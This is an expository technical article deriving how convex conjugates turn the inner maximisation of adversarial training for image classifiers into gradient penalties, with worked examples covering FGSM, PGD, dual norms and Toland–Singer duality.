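# Convex-conjugate reformulations of adversarial robustness objectives for neural networks

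## What is the inner maximisation, and what is a convex conjugate?

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to stay correct when someone makes small, deliberately chosen changes to its input. The usual way to train a neural network for it is adversarial training, in which an algorithm searches at every step for the change to each training input that increases the loss the most, and the network learns from the altered input. The search takes a lot of computation, and there is generally no way to be sure it has found the worst change. Convex-conjugate reformulations replace the search with a formula. They approximate the loss as linear near each input, then use an operation from convex analysis, the convex conjugate, to find the worst case of that approximation in closed form. The result is a penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.

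### The adversarial training objective

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial example" for an input that looks the same as a correctly classified one but that the network gets wrong. They altered a set of photographs by an average of about 0.0065 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, labelled the altered photographs as ostriches. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a classifier still got 51% of the images right after random Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 had made them hardly readable, but optimised perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. So the direction of a perturbation matters much more than its size. The definition has barely changed since then. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*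 (2026) still defines an adversarial example as a natural-looking input that is very close to a real one but produces a different and incorrect output.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the training problem in the form that most later work uses:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

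Here $x$ is an input, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the network's weights and $L$ the training loss, a number that is large when the network does badly. The attacker picks a perturbation $\delta$ whose size in a chosen norm is at most the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$. The inner maximisation is the maximum over $\delta$, and the outer problem is the minimum over $\theta$. In practice, the expectation is an average over the training set.

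The maximum makes the objective attractive because, if the worst-case loss at an input is small enough, no perturbation within the budget fools the network there, whatever algorithm the attacker runs. It also makes the objective awkward to optimise, because the outer step depends on the inner one. Danskin's theorem addresses this when $L$ is continuously differentiable. If $\delta$ attains the maximum, then the gradient of the loss in $\theta$ at $x+\delta$, with $\delta$ held fixed, gives a direction in which to improve the worst case. Real networks don't meet these conditions, because their ReLU units (which output the larger of zero and their input) have kinks and the search returns only an approximate maximiser. Mądry and colleagues used this gradient anyway and found that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

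### Searching for the worst perturbation

A network's loss is not concave in $\delta$. If it were, every local maximum would be global, and gradient ascent would find it. Instead, the loss can have many separate peaks, and gradient ascent stops at whichever one it reaches. That point is a permitted perturbation, so the loss there can't exceed the maximum. Gradient ascent therefore gives a lower bound on the maximum loss, with no indication of how far below the maximum it lies.

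The cheapest search takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input once and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction of the gradient's sign:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

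With $\varepsilon = 0.007$, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, this changed how GoogLeNet, another image network, classified a photograph.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each new point. (The name survives from minimisation. Here it descends on the negative loss, so it climbs.) With step size $\alpha$, the update for a budget on the largest pixel change is

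$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big)$$

where $\Pi$ returns any point that has strayed outside the budget to the nearest point inside it. For this kind of budget that just means clipping each pixel's change to the range from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues trained with 7 steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255. Seven such steps could carry a pixel 14 levels, so the projection does real work. Each step also needs its own gradient computation, which brings the count to about eight per weight update where ordinary training needs one.

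A stronger search finds errors that a weaker one misses. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. The network and the perturbation budget were the same for all three attacks, so the drop from 56.1% to 45.8% is due to the better search.

There is evidence that PGD finds losses close to the maximum. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, although the peaks were far apart. They took this as a sign that attacks using only gradients would not do much better, but granted that some isolated, much higher peak could still exist. *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023) points out that evaluating a network with even strong attacks gives only a lower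 bound on its true robust error, and that this bound may be substantially too low.

The tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* describes two alternatives to gradient search. Exact combinatorial optimisation finds the true maximum, and convex relaxation gives a provable upper bound. The conjugate approach instead replaces the loss with its linear approximation at the clean input and solves the resulting easier problem exactly, using only one gradient.

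### The loss gradient and the saliency map

The gradient in question is the loss gradient, $g = \nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)$, taken at the clean input. It has one entry per pixel, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. For a small perturbation,

$$L(\theta,x+\delta,y) \approx L(\theta,x,y) + \langle g,\delta\rangle$$

where $\langle g,\delta\rangle$ is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries.

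A saliency map is also a gradient with respect to the input, but of the network's output for one class rather than of the loss. Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024), in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, define it as $\nabla_x f_{\theta,c}(x)$, where $f_{\theta,c}(x)$ is the probability that the network assigns to class $c$. Practitioners display it as an image to see which pixels the classification depends on. The class $c$ may be the true label or the class with the highest predicted probability, whereas the loss gradient always uses the true label.

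When $c$ is the true label, the two are proportional. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is $L = -\log f_{\theta,y}(x)$, and the chain rule gives

$$g = -\frac{1}{f_{\theta,y}(x)}\,\nabla_x f_{\theta,y}(x)$$

So the loss gradient is the saliency map with its sign reversed, multiplied by a factor that depends on the network's confidence. Gong and colleagues print this factor as $f_{\theta,y}$, but the chain rule gives $1/f_{\theta,y}$. Both are close to 1 on inputs that the network fits with near certainty, but at a probability of 0.1 they are 0.1 and 10 respectively. With more than two classes, the saliency map for any other class $c$ need not be parallel to $g$.

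### Norms and dual norms

A norm measures the size of a vector. *Convex Optimization* (Habring, 2026) gives the standard conditions: only the zero vector has size zero, multiplying a vector by a number multiplies its size by that number's absolute value, and the size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes. The norms that matter here are the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest absolute entry; the $\ell_2$ norm, which is ordinary Euclidean length; and the $\ell_1$ norm, which is the sum of the absolute entries. The vector $(3,-4)$ has sizes 4, 5 and 7 respectively. In one dimension, all three norms equal $|x|$.

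Each norm has a dual norm, which measures how large an inner product a vector can produce with a vector of size at most 1:

$$\|g\|_* = \sup_{\|u\|\le 1}\langle g,u\rangle$$

The supremum, "sup", is the least upper bound, which equals the maximum wherever a maximum exists. For a one-dimensional example, suppose we measure size by $2|x|$ instead of $|x|$. The numbers of size at most 1 then form the interval from $-1/2$ to $1/2$, and the largest product of $g$ with any of them is $|g|/2$. In general, using a larger norm for $u$ gives a smaller dual norm.

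Now take $g=(3,-4)$ and let $u$ range over vectors of $\ell_\infty$ norm at most 1. The inner product of $g$ and $u$ is largest at $u=(1,-1)$, where each entry is at its limit and matches the sign of $g$. The maximum is $3+4=7$, which is the $\ell_1$ norm of $g$. If the $\ell_2$ norm of $u$ is at most 1 instead, the best choice is $u=(0.6,-0.8)$, which points along $g$ and gives 5, the $\ell_2$ norm of $g$. So $\ell_1$ is the dual of $\ell_\infty$, and $\ell_2$ is its own dual. In general, the dual of $\ell_p$ is $\ell_q$ with $1/p+1/q=1$, because Hölder's inequality gives the upper bound and some vector always attains it.

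### From constraints to conjugates

The inner maximisation has the constraint $\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon$, and the convex conjugate handles constraints by turning them into penalties. The penalty for a set $C$ is its indicator function $I_C$, which is 0 on $C$ and $+\infty$ everywhere else. For example, the indicator of $[-1,1]$ on the real line is 0 at $0.9$ and $+\infty$ at $1.1$. Maximising a quantity over $C$ is the same as maximising that quantity minus $I_C$ over the whole space, because subtracting $I_C$ leaves the quantity unchanged on $C$ and makes it $-\infty$ everywhere else.

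The support function of $C$ records how far the set extends in each direction:

$$\sigma_C(g) = \sup_{\delta\in C}\langle g,\delta\rangle$$

The support function of $C=[-1,1]$ is $|g|$, since the maximum is attained at 1 when $g$ is positive and at $-1$ when $g$ is negative. The support function is asymmetric when the interval is not centred at zero. For $[-1,3]$, it is $3g$ when $g$ is positive and $-g$ when $g$ is negative.

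The convex conjugate generalises this from sets to arbitrary costs. For a function $h$ that is finite somewhere and never $-\infty$, it is

$$h^*(g) = \sup_{\delta}\big\{\langle g,\delta\rangle - h(\delta)\big\}$$

In economic terms, $h^*(g)$ is the best profit available at prices $g$ to a buyer who chooses $\delta$, receives $\langle g,\delta\rangle$ and pays $h(\delta)$. With the one-dimensional cost $h(\delta)=\delta^2/2$, the profit $g\delta-\delta^2/2$ peaks at $\delta=g$, so $h^*(g)=g^2/2$. *Convex conjugates, and Marginal duality* (2026), a set of lecture notes from the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago (TTIC), uses the same calculation to show that the conjugate of $|\delta|^p/p$ is $|g|^q/q$ for any $p>1$, with $p$ and $q$ paired as they are for norms. When $h=I_C$, the conjugate is the support function of $C$.

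The conjugate of $h$ is convex whatever the shape of $h$ (*Lectures on optimization*, 2026), because for each fixed $\delta$ the expression in braces is linear in $g$ plus a constant, and a supremum of such functions is convex.

Two facts about conjugates recur throughout the subject. The Fenchel–Young inequality follows at once from the definition, since the best profit is at least the profit from any particular choice:

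$$h(\delta) + h^*(g) \ge \langle g,\delta\rangle$$

For the quadratic cost in one dimension, the inequality is $\delta^2/2+g^2/2\ge g\delta$, which rearranges to $(g-\delta)^2\ge 0$. Equality holds exactly at the best choices of $\delta$. When $h$ is convex and closed (its graph, together with everything above it, forms a closed set), these are the points where $g$ is a subgradient of $h$, meaning that the linear function with slope $g$ that touches $h$ at $\delta$ never rises above $h$. For the quadratic cost, this happens only at $\delta=g$.

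The other fact is that the biconjugate $h^{**}$, obtained by conjugating twice, never exceeds $h$. The Fenchel–Moreau theorem gives equality at every point when $h$ is closed and convex. For other functions, the biconjugate is below $h$ at some points. The TTIC notes plot the two-valley function $\min\{(x-1)^2+1,\,(x+1)^2+1\}$, which equals 2 at the ridge between the valleys. Its biconjugate equals 1 everywhere between them.

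Conjugation also discards detail about which perturbations an attacker can choose. Suppose one attacker can choose any $\delta$ in $[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]$ and another can choose only $-\varepsilon$ or $\varepsilon$. The indicator functions of both sets have the conjugate $\varepsilon|g|$, so the attackers are equally strong against a linear loss. Against a curved loss, the first attacker can be stronger because the maximum may lie strictly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$.

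### The conjugate of a budget

The hard budget of adversarial training is the indicator of the ball $B_\varepsilon$ of all $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon$. Its conjugate takes a few lines:

$$I_{B_\varepsilon}^*(g) = \sup_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\langle g,\delta\rangle = \sup_{\|u\|\le 1}\langle g,\varepsilon u\rangle = \varepsilon\,\|g\|_*$$

The first equality drops every $\delta$ outside the ball, where the penalty is infinite. The second substitutes $\delta=\varepsilon u$. The third uses the definition of the dual norm, which is the support function of the unit ball (Davenport, Egerstedt and Romberg, lecture notes, 2021).

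The conjugate of a *norm* is the indicator of the dual norm's unit ball, not the dual norm itself, a point that *Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties* (2011) flags as surprising and misleading. In one dimension, the supremum of $g\delta-|\delta|$ over $\delta$ is 0 if $|g|\le 1$ and infinite otherwise, so the conjugate imposes a budget on $g$. Conversely, the conjugate of a budget on $\delta$ is a norm of $g$.

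With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $0.1$ and $g=(3,-4)$, the formula gives $0.1\times 7=0.7$, attained by the FGSM perturbation $(0.1,-0.1)$. Goodfellow and colleagues derived the same result without mentioning conjugates, using the identity $\langle w,\mathrm{sign}(w)\rangle=\|w\|_1$. They also observed that if $g$ has $n$ entries of average magnitude $m$, the gain is $\varepsilon mn$, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$. A perturbation too small to see can therefore cause a large change in the output.

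The formula above solves the maximisation of $\langle g,\delta\rangle$, which is linear in $\delta$. The inner maximisation of adversarial training instead uses the true loss $L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$, and for a deep network the linear approximation can fail well inside the budget. For example, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that clean images and their FGSM versions lie in different linear regions of the network. Whether the formula is useful for training therefore depends on when a maximisation over $\delta$ can be replaced by a function of the gradient at the clean input.

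## How does the conjugate turn an attack into a gradient penalty?

Suppose an attacker may choose any perturbation $\delta$ of an input but pays a perturbation cost $h(\delta)$ for it. Adversarial training against this attacker replaces the loss at each training input with

$$\max_{\delta}\big\{L(\theta,x+\delta,y)-h(\delta)\big\}$$

If $h$ is the indicator of a ball of radius $\varepsilon$, this is the usual inner maximisation. Other choices of $h$ replace the fixed limit with a penalty that grows with the size of the change, or penalise changes to some pixels more than others. In each case, a short calculation turns the attack into a penalty on the loss gradient.

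### The conjugate identity

With $\theta$ and $y$ fixed, write $L(x)$ for the clean loss. The calculation starts by replacing the loss at $x+\delta$ with its linear approximation, $L(x)+\langle g,\delta\rangle$. Subtracting the cost and maximising then gives

$$\sup_{\delta}\big\{L(x)+\langle g,\delta\rangle-h(\delta)\big\}=L(x)+\sup_{\delta}\big\{\langle g,\delta\rangle-h(\delta)\big\}=L(x)+h^*(g)$$

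The clean loss does not depend on $\delta$, so it comes out of the supremum. The remaining supremum is, by definition, the convex conjugate of $h$ evaluated at the loss gradient. Gong and colleagues state this identity for a general $h$. Only the linearisation is approximate, and the other steps are exact for any $h$, convex or not, that is finite somewhere and never $-\infty$.

The term $h^*(g)$ is the conjugate penalty. Training now adjusts the weights to minimise the average of $L(x)+h^*(g)$. The penalty depends on the weights through $g$, so each training step differentiates a gradient, which takes some extra computation.

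The running example is a three-pixel image with loss gradient $g=(3,-1,0.5)$. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\varepsilon=0.1$, the attacker moves every pixel by 0.1 in whichever direction raises the loss. This increases the linearised loss by $0.3+0.1+0.05=0.45$, which is $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$.

If the three signs were random instead, the average change would be zero, with a standard deviation of 0.32. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) makes the general point that the dual norm appears only because the attacker fits each entry of $\delta$ to the gradient, so the contributions add up, whereas those of random noise would tend to cancel.

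### The best perturbation is a gradient of the penalty

The penalty also determines which perturbation the attacker should choose. Suppose $\hat\delta$ attains the supremum for the gradient $g$. If the gradient were some other vector $g'$, the attacker could still choose $\hat\delta$, though it might no longer be the best choice. Therefore

$$h^*(g')\;\ge\;\langle g',\hat\delta\rangle-h(\hat\delta)\;=\;h^*(g)+\langle g'-g,\hat\delta\rangle$$

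This inequality holds for all $g'$, so $\hat\delta$ is by definition a subgradient of $h^*$ at $g$. Conversely, when $h$ is closed and convex, every subgradient of $h^*$ at $g$ is a best perturbation, by the equality case of the Fenchel–Young inequality. If $h^*$ is also differentiable at $g$, the only best perturbation is $\nabla h^*(g)$.

The converse does need convexity. For the one-pixel attacker who can choose only $-\varepsilon$ or $\varepsilon$, the penalty is $\varepsilon|g|$. At $g=0$, 0 is a subgradient of this penalty, but the attacker can't choose 0.

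FGSM is the special case of an $\ell_\infty$ budget. The penalty is then $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$, and its derivative with respect to each nonzero $g_i$ is $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$, which is the FGSM perturbation of pixel $i$. Where $g_i=0$, changing pixel $i$ has no effect on the linearised loss, so any value from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$ is equally good. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, set $\mathrm{sign}(0)$ to 0, which is one of the valid choices. FGSM therefore solves the linearised problem exactly, and PGD can find a higher loss within the same budget only because the loss is not linear.

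### A dictionary of costs and penalties

The table below applies the identity to seven costs. The example column gives the penalty, followed by the best perturbation. In these examples, pixels 1 and 2 form one group and pixel 3 forms another, the piecewise quadratic cost has $\varepsilon_1=\varepsilon_2=0.1$, and the weights are $w=(0.5,1,2)$.

| Perturbation cost $h(\delta)$ | Conjugate penalty $h^*(g)$ | Best perturbation | Example |
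|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ ball: $0$ if $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon$, otherwise $\infty$ | $\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert_1$ | $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$ | 0.45 at (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) |
| $\ell_2$ ball: $0$ if $\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon$, otherwise $\infty$ | $\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert_2$ | $\varepsilon g/\lVert g\rVert_2$ | 0.32 at (0.094, −0.031, 0.016) |
| $\ell_1$ ball: $0$ if $\lVert\delta\rVert_1\le\varepsilon$, otherwise $\infty$ | $\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert_\infty$ | whole budget on the largest entry of $g$ | 0.30 at (0.1, 0, 0) |
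| Group ball: $0$ if $\lVert\delta_S\rVert_2\le\varepsilon$ for every group $S$, otherwise $\infty$ | $\varepsilon\sum_S\lVert g_S\rVert_2$ | $\varepsilon g_S/\lVert g_S\rVert_2$ in each group | 0.37 at (0.095, −0.032, 0.1) |
| Squared: $\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2/(4\varepsilon)$ | $\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert_2^2$ | $2\varepsilon g$ | 1.025 at (0.6, −0.2, 0.1) |
| Piecewise quadratic: $\sum_i\max(\lvert\delta_i\rvert-\varepsilon_1,0)^2/(4\varepsilon_2)$ | $\varepsilon_1\lVert g\rVert_1+\varepsilon_2\lVert g\rVert_2^2$ | $\varepsilon_1\mathrm{sign}(g)+2\varepsilon_2 g$ | 1.475 at (0.7, −0.3, 0.2) |
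| Weighted quadratic: $\sum_i\delta_i^2/(4\varepsilon w_i)$ | $\varepsilon\sum_i w_i g_i^2$ | $2\varepsilon w_i g_i$ in pixel $i$ | 0.60 at (0.3, −0.2, 0.2) |

The first three rows are instances of the formula $\varepsilon\|g\|_*$ for a norm ball. Lyu and colleagues used Lagrange multipliers to derive the best perturbation for any $\ell_p$ budget. With $1/p+1/q=1$, their solution is

$$\hat\delta_i=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\left(\frac{|g_i|}{\|g\|_q}\right)^{q-1}$$

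Substituting the optimal perturbation into $\langle g,\delta\rangle$ gives $\varepsilon\|g\|_q$. As $p$ goes to infinity, $q$ goes to 1, the exponent $q-1$ goes to 0, and the formula becomes FGSM. With $p=2$, the perturbation points along the gradient. As $p$ goes to 1, the exponent grows without limit and the whole budget goes to the pixel with the largest $|g_i|$. If several pixels tie, the attacker can split the budget among them in any proportions. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) states this in a lemma.

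*Parseval Networks* (2017), which attributes the linearised attack to Shaham and colleagues, gives the $\ell_2$ solution as $\varepsilon g$, without dividing by the norm of $g$. In the example, that vector has length 0.32, more than three times the budget. Apart from a factor of 2, $\varepsilon g$ is the best perturbation for the squared cost.

The group ball gives each group of pixels, such as a patch of the image, its own $\ell_2$ budget. The groups don't overlap, so the maximisation splits into one $\ell_2$ problem per group and the penalties add up. The total is the $\ell_2$ penalty if all the pixels form one group, and the $\ell_1$ penalty if every pixel is its own group. The example's 0.37 falls between the two.

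The squared cost splits pixel by pixel. In each pixel the attacker maximises $g_i\delta_i-\delta_i^2/(4\varepsilon)$, which peaks at $\delta_i=2\varepsilon g_i$ with value $\varepsilon g_i^2$. In the example, the gain $\langle g,\delta\rangle$ is 2.05 and the cost is 1.025, leaving a difference of 1.025. A similar calculation works for other norms. With cost $\|\delta\|^2/(2\varepsilon)$, a perturbation of size $t$ gains at most $t\|g\|_*$, and $t\|g\|_*-t^2/(2\varepsilon)$ is largest at $t=\varepsilon\|g\|_*$, so the penalty is $\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\|g\|_*^2$.

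The piecewise quadratic cost is zero for changes of up to $\varepsilon_1$ per pixel and grows quadratically beyond that. If $g_i>0$, the attacker first changes the pixel by $\varepsilon_1$, gaining $\varepsilon_1 g_i$, and then by a further $s$, for an additional net gain of $g_i s-s^2/(4\varepsilon_2)$. This additional gain is largest at $s=2\varepsilon_2 g_i$, where it equals $\varepsilon_2 g_i^2$. Summing both gains over all pixels gives the elastic net, a penalty used in regression to get sparse solutions that are more stable than those of the $\ell_1$ norm alone.

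The calculation for the weighted quadratic cost is the same as for the squared cost, with $\varepsilon w_i$ in place of $\varepsilon$. A large weight lowers the cost of changing a pixel, so the pixel's gradient is penalised heavily. Gong and colleagues set the weights from maps of where human experts look, with large weights on the regions that experts ignore. They acknowledge that the derivation needs every $w_i$ to be positive, but in their experiments they let the weights of the most-viewed pixels go negative because they found that this aligned the saliency maps better. With a negative weight, the cost decreases as the change grows, so the supremum is infinite and the perturbation they used is no longer the best response to any cost in the family.

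Comparing rows at the same $\varepsilon$ can mislead, because a ball of radius 0.1 is a different size in each norm. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest giving an $\ell_p$ attack on $n$ pixels a budget of $\varepsilon_\infty n^{1/p}$, which keeps the typical change per pixel fixed. With $n=3$ and $\varepsilon_\infty=0.1$, the $\ell_2$ budget becomes 0.173 and the $\ell_1$ budget 0.3. The penalties are then 0.45 for $\ell_\infty$, 0.55 for $\ell_2$ and 0.90 for $\ell_1$, the reverse of their order at equal $\varepsilon$.

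### Keeping pixels in range

A real image also limits the attacker from outside the budget, since no pixel can be darker than black or brighter than white. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes the usual remedy, which is to clip the perturbed image back into the valid range. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the conjugate takes care of this limit exactly. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, pixel $i$ can rise by at most $\min(\varepsilon,1-x_i)$ and fall by at most $\min(\varepsilon,x_i)$. The permitted perturbations still form a box, only now an off-centre one, and the penalty is its support function:

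$$h^*(g)=\sum_{i:\,g_i>0} g_i\min(\varepsilon,1-x_i)\;+\sum_{i:\,g_i<0}|g_i|\min(\varepsilon,x_i)$$

Suppose the three pixels have values 0.95, 0.5 and 0. The first can now rise by only 0.05, so the penalty falls from 0.45 to 0.30. A black pixel whose gradient is negative contributes nothing, which matters for datasets such as MNIST, where most of each image is black. The penalty is also no longer a norm of $g$, because it depends directly on $x$.

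Clipping the FGSM image gives the best perturbation for this box because each pixel has its own limit. Under an $\ell_2$ budget, which all the pixels share, clipping no longer gives the best perturbation. In the example, clipping the first pixel's change from 0.094 to 0.05 gives a gain of 0.19 but leaves part of the budget unused. Dividing the rest between the other two pixels in proportion to their gradients raises the gain to 0.25.

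### Hard budgets and soft penalties

The choice between a ball and a quadratic cost changes both the exponent on the norm and how the best perturbation scales with the gradient. Doubling the gradient under a hard budget doubles the penalty and leaves the best perturbation unchanged, while under the squared cost it quadruples the penalty and doubles the perturbation. The attack with soft penalty $\|\delta\|_2^2/(4\varepsilon)$ gives the same perturbation as a hard $\ell_2$ budget of $2\varepsilon\|g\|_2$, so inputs with larger gradients in effect get a larger budget. Two inputs with gradient norms of 1 and 10 contribute to the training penalty in the ratio 1 to 10 under a hard budget and 1 to 100 under the soft penalty.

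Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, argue for the soft version. A hard budget commits the defender to one scale, they say, and training may overlook an attack that needs only a slightly larger perturbation. With a quadratic cost, an attack can be of any size. (For the hard budget they print the penalty's weight as one over the radius. The conjugate gives the radius itself.)

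The linearisation has to be accurate at the best perturbation, which may be far from the original input. In the example, the squared cost raises the first pixel by 0.6, on a scale where the distance from black to white is 1. The whole perturbation has length 0.64, compared with 0.1 under the $\ell_2$ ball. For a smooth loss, the leading error of a linear approximation grows with the square of the distance along a given direction, so here it is about 41 times as large as it would be at length 0.1. If the gradient doubled, the first pixel would have to move by 1.2, which is more than the full range from black to white. Under this cost, $\varepsilon=0.1$ therefore doesn't guarantee a small perturbation, because its size also depends on the network.

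Finlay and Oberman's result for the soft problem with cost $\|\delta\|^2/(2\varepsilon)$ requires $\varepsilon<1/C$, where $C$ bounds the curvature of the loss. This condition ensures that the cost curves upwards faster than the loss. Without it, the loss may grow faster than the cost, in which case the attacker's true gain has no maximum, even though $h^*(g)$ is finite.

In their gaze-map experiments, Gong and colleagues divided the gradient by its $\ell_2$ norm to stabilise training, and they did something similar in multi-step training with the elastic net. With equal weights, this division changes the perturbation from $2\varepsilon g$ to $2\varepsilon g/\|g\|_2$, which again has a fixed size and is the best perturbation for a hard $\ell_2$ budget of $2\varepsilon$. To first order, training then penalises the gradient's norm rather than its squared norm.

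### How the idea developed

The gradient penalty predates adversarial examples by more than twenty years. Drucker and Le Cun (1991), in *Improving generalization performance in character recognition*, proposed double backpropagation, which adds to the training loss a term that grows when small changes in the input change the output. They wanted the network to do better on new characters. *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation* (1992) developed the method further. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) revived it as a defence and wrote the extra term for cross-entropy as $\lambda\|g\|_2^2$.

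According to the dictionary, that term is the conjugate of the soft cost $\|\delta\|_2^2/(4\lambda)$. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues equate double backpropagation with training on $\ell_2$-bounded attacks, which is right only if the gradient norm in the penalty is not squared. They show more generally that, for any norm, if half of the training loss comes from clean inputs and half from attacked ones, then to first order the network trains on the clean loss plus $\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\|g\|_*$.

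Goodfellow and colleagues had already linearised the loss to obtain FGSM when Lyu and colleagues turned the attack into a gradient penalty in 2015. Lyu and colleagues wrote the min-max problem for a general $\ell_p$ budget, linearised the inner maximisation, solved it and substituted the solution back, which left the dual norm of the gradient as a regulariser. They believed this was the first general method for penalising the loss gradient in complex models, although double backpropagation had a good claim to being first. They favoured $p=2$, arguing that the $\ell_1$ penalty treats directions unequally and the $\ell_\infty$ penalty acts on only one of them.

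They trained on the perturbed inputs and used the penalty only to explain why that should help. On MNIST, training with the $p=2$ perturbation cut the test error of a maxout network that did not use the images' spatial layout from 0.94% to 0.78%, compared with 0.84% for FGSM. This is weak evidence of robustness, because they measured robustness under Gaussian noise and did not attack the trained networks.

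Ororbia, Kifer and Giles (2016), in *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization*, used the subgradient statement in reverse. Their framework, DataGrad, starts from a penalty $R(g)$ and takes $\nabla R(g)$ as the attack direction. An $\ell_1$ penalty gives the sign of the gradient, which is the FGSM direction. To avoid second derivatives, they approximated the penalty's gradient with respect to the network parameters by a finite difference between the loss's parameter gradients at the attacked and clean inputs. If the penalty weight equals the attack step size, the clean terms cancel, leaving ordinary training on adversarial examples.

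Methods that find the worst perturbation and then treat it as fixed while updating the weights drop a term from the derivative. For a smooth problem with an exact maximiser, this term is zero, again by Danskin's theorem, so Ororbia and colleagues were wrong to criticise these methods on the grounds that it is generally nonzero when the budget binds. The term vanishes because the loss gradient at the maximum points straight out of the ball, while the maximiser can only move along the ball's surface as the weights change.

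The dual norm is enough for the norm balls in these papers, so they can do without the conjugate. The general statement by Gong, Dou and Farnia in 2024 is useful for costs that are not norm balls, and it lets a designer start with the penalty. They chose a penalty that would give the gradient the structure they wanted, such as sparsity by patches or an elastic net, and took the penalty's conjugate to find the attack to train against.

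A gradient penalty corresponds to an attack in this way only if it is closed and convex, because every conjugate is. The number of nonzero entries in $g$, for example, is not convex. Its conjugate is 0 at $\delta=0$ and infinite everywhere else, so the corresponding attacker can't change the image, and training against it is ordinary training.

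## When is the reformulation exact, and when is it only a bound?

The conjugate penalty is exact for the linearised attack, so any error comes from the linearisation. Whether the penalty is too small or too large depends on how the loss curves in the input. With the weights, input and label fixed, the loss is a function of the perturbation alone, $F(\delta)=L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$. Then $F(0)$ is the clean loss $L(x)$, the gradient of $F$ at 0 is $g$, and the attacker's true problem is to maximise $F(\delta)-h(\delta)$.

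### Convex losses

Suppose that $F$ is closed and convex, finite somewhere and never $-\infty$. Toland–Singer duality then gives

$$\sup_{\delta}\{F(\delta)-h(\delta)\}=\sup_{v}\{h^*(v)-F^*(v)\}$$

John Toland developed this kind of duality in 1978 and 1979 for differences of convex functions, and *Knowledge-Guided Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) still uses it in proofs. Singer (1979), in *A Fenchel-Rockafellar type duality theorem for maximization*, proved the version above, in which $h$ can be any function at all. The proof takes two lines. By the Fenchel–Moreau theorem, $F$ equals its own biconjugate, so

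$$\sup_{\delta}\{F(\delta)-h(\delta)\}=\sup_{\delta}\sup_{v}\{\langle v,\delta\rangle-F^*(v)-h(\delta)\}$$

$$=\sup_{v}\Big\{\sup_{\delta}\{\langle v,\delta\rangle-h(\delta)\}-F^*(v)\Big\}=\sup_{v}\{h^*(v)-F^*(v)\}$$

The only other step is swapping two suprema, which is always allowed.

Now try $v=g$. A convex function lies above its tangent, so $F(\delta)\ge L(x)+\langle g,\delta\rangle$ for every $\delta$, with equality at $\delta=0$. Rearranging gives $F^*(g)=-L(x)$. The choice $v=g$ therefore contributes $L(x)+h^*(g)$ to the right-hand side, and a supremum is at least as large as any one of its candidates:

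$$\sup_{\delta}\{F(\delta)-h(\delta)\}\;\ge\;L(x)+h^*(g)$$

For a convex $F$, the clean loss plus the conjugate penalty is a lower bound on the true worst-case loss, so the training objective can underestimate how much an attack raises the loss.

The tangent alone gives this inequality. Duality also shows which $v$ would make the formula exact. If $\hat\delta$ is a worst-case perturbation, then every subgradient of $F$ at $\hat\delta$ is an optimal $v$. *Solving polyhedral d.c. optimization problems via concave minimization* (2019) states this for general differences of convex functions. The conjugate penalty uses the loss gradient at the clean image, but the exact formula needs the gradient at the attacked image, which requires solving the attack first.

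One can search for the maximum of $F-h$ by alternating between computing the gradient of $F$ at the current perturbation and finding the best perturbation for that gradient. If $F$ is convex, no round lowers $F-h$. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget and a start at the clean image, the first round is FGSM, and each later round takes a full FGSM step from the clean image using the newest gradient. Like PGD, this method can stop short of the global maximum.

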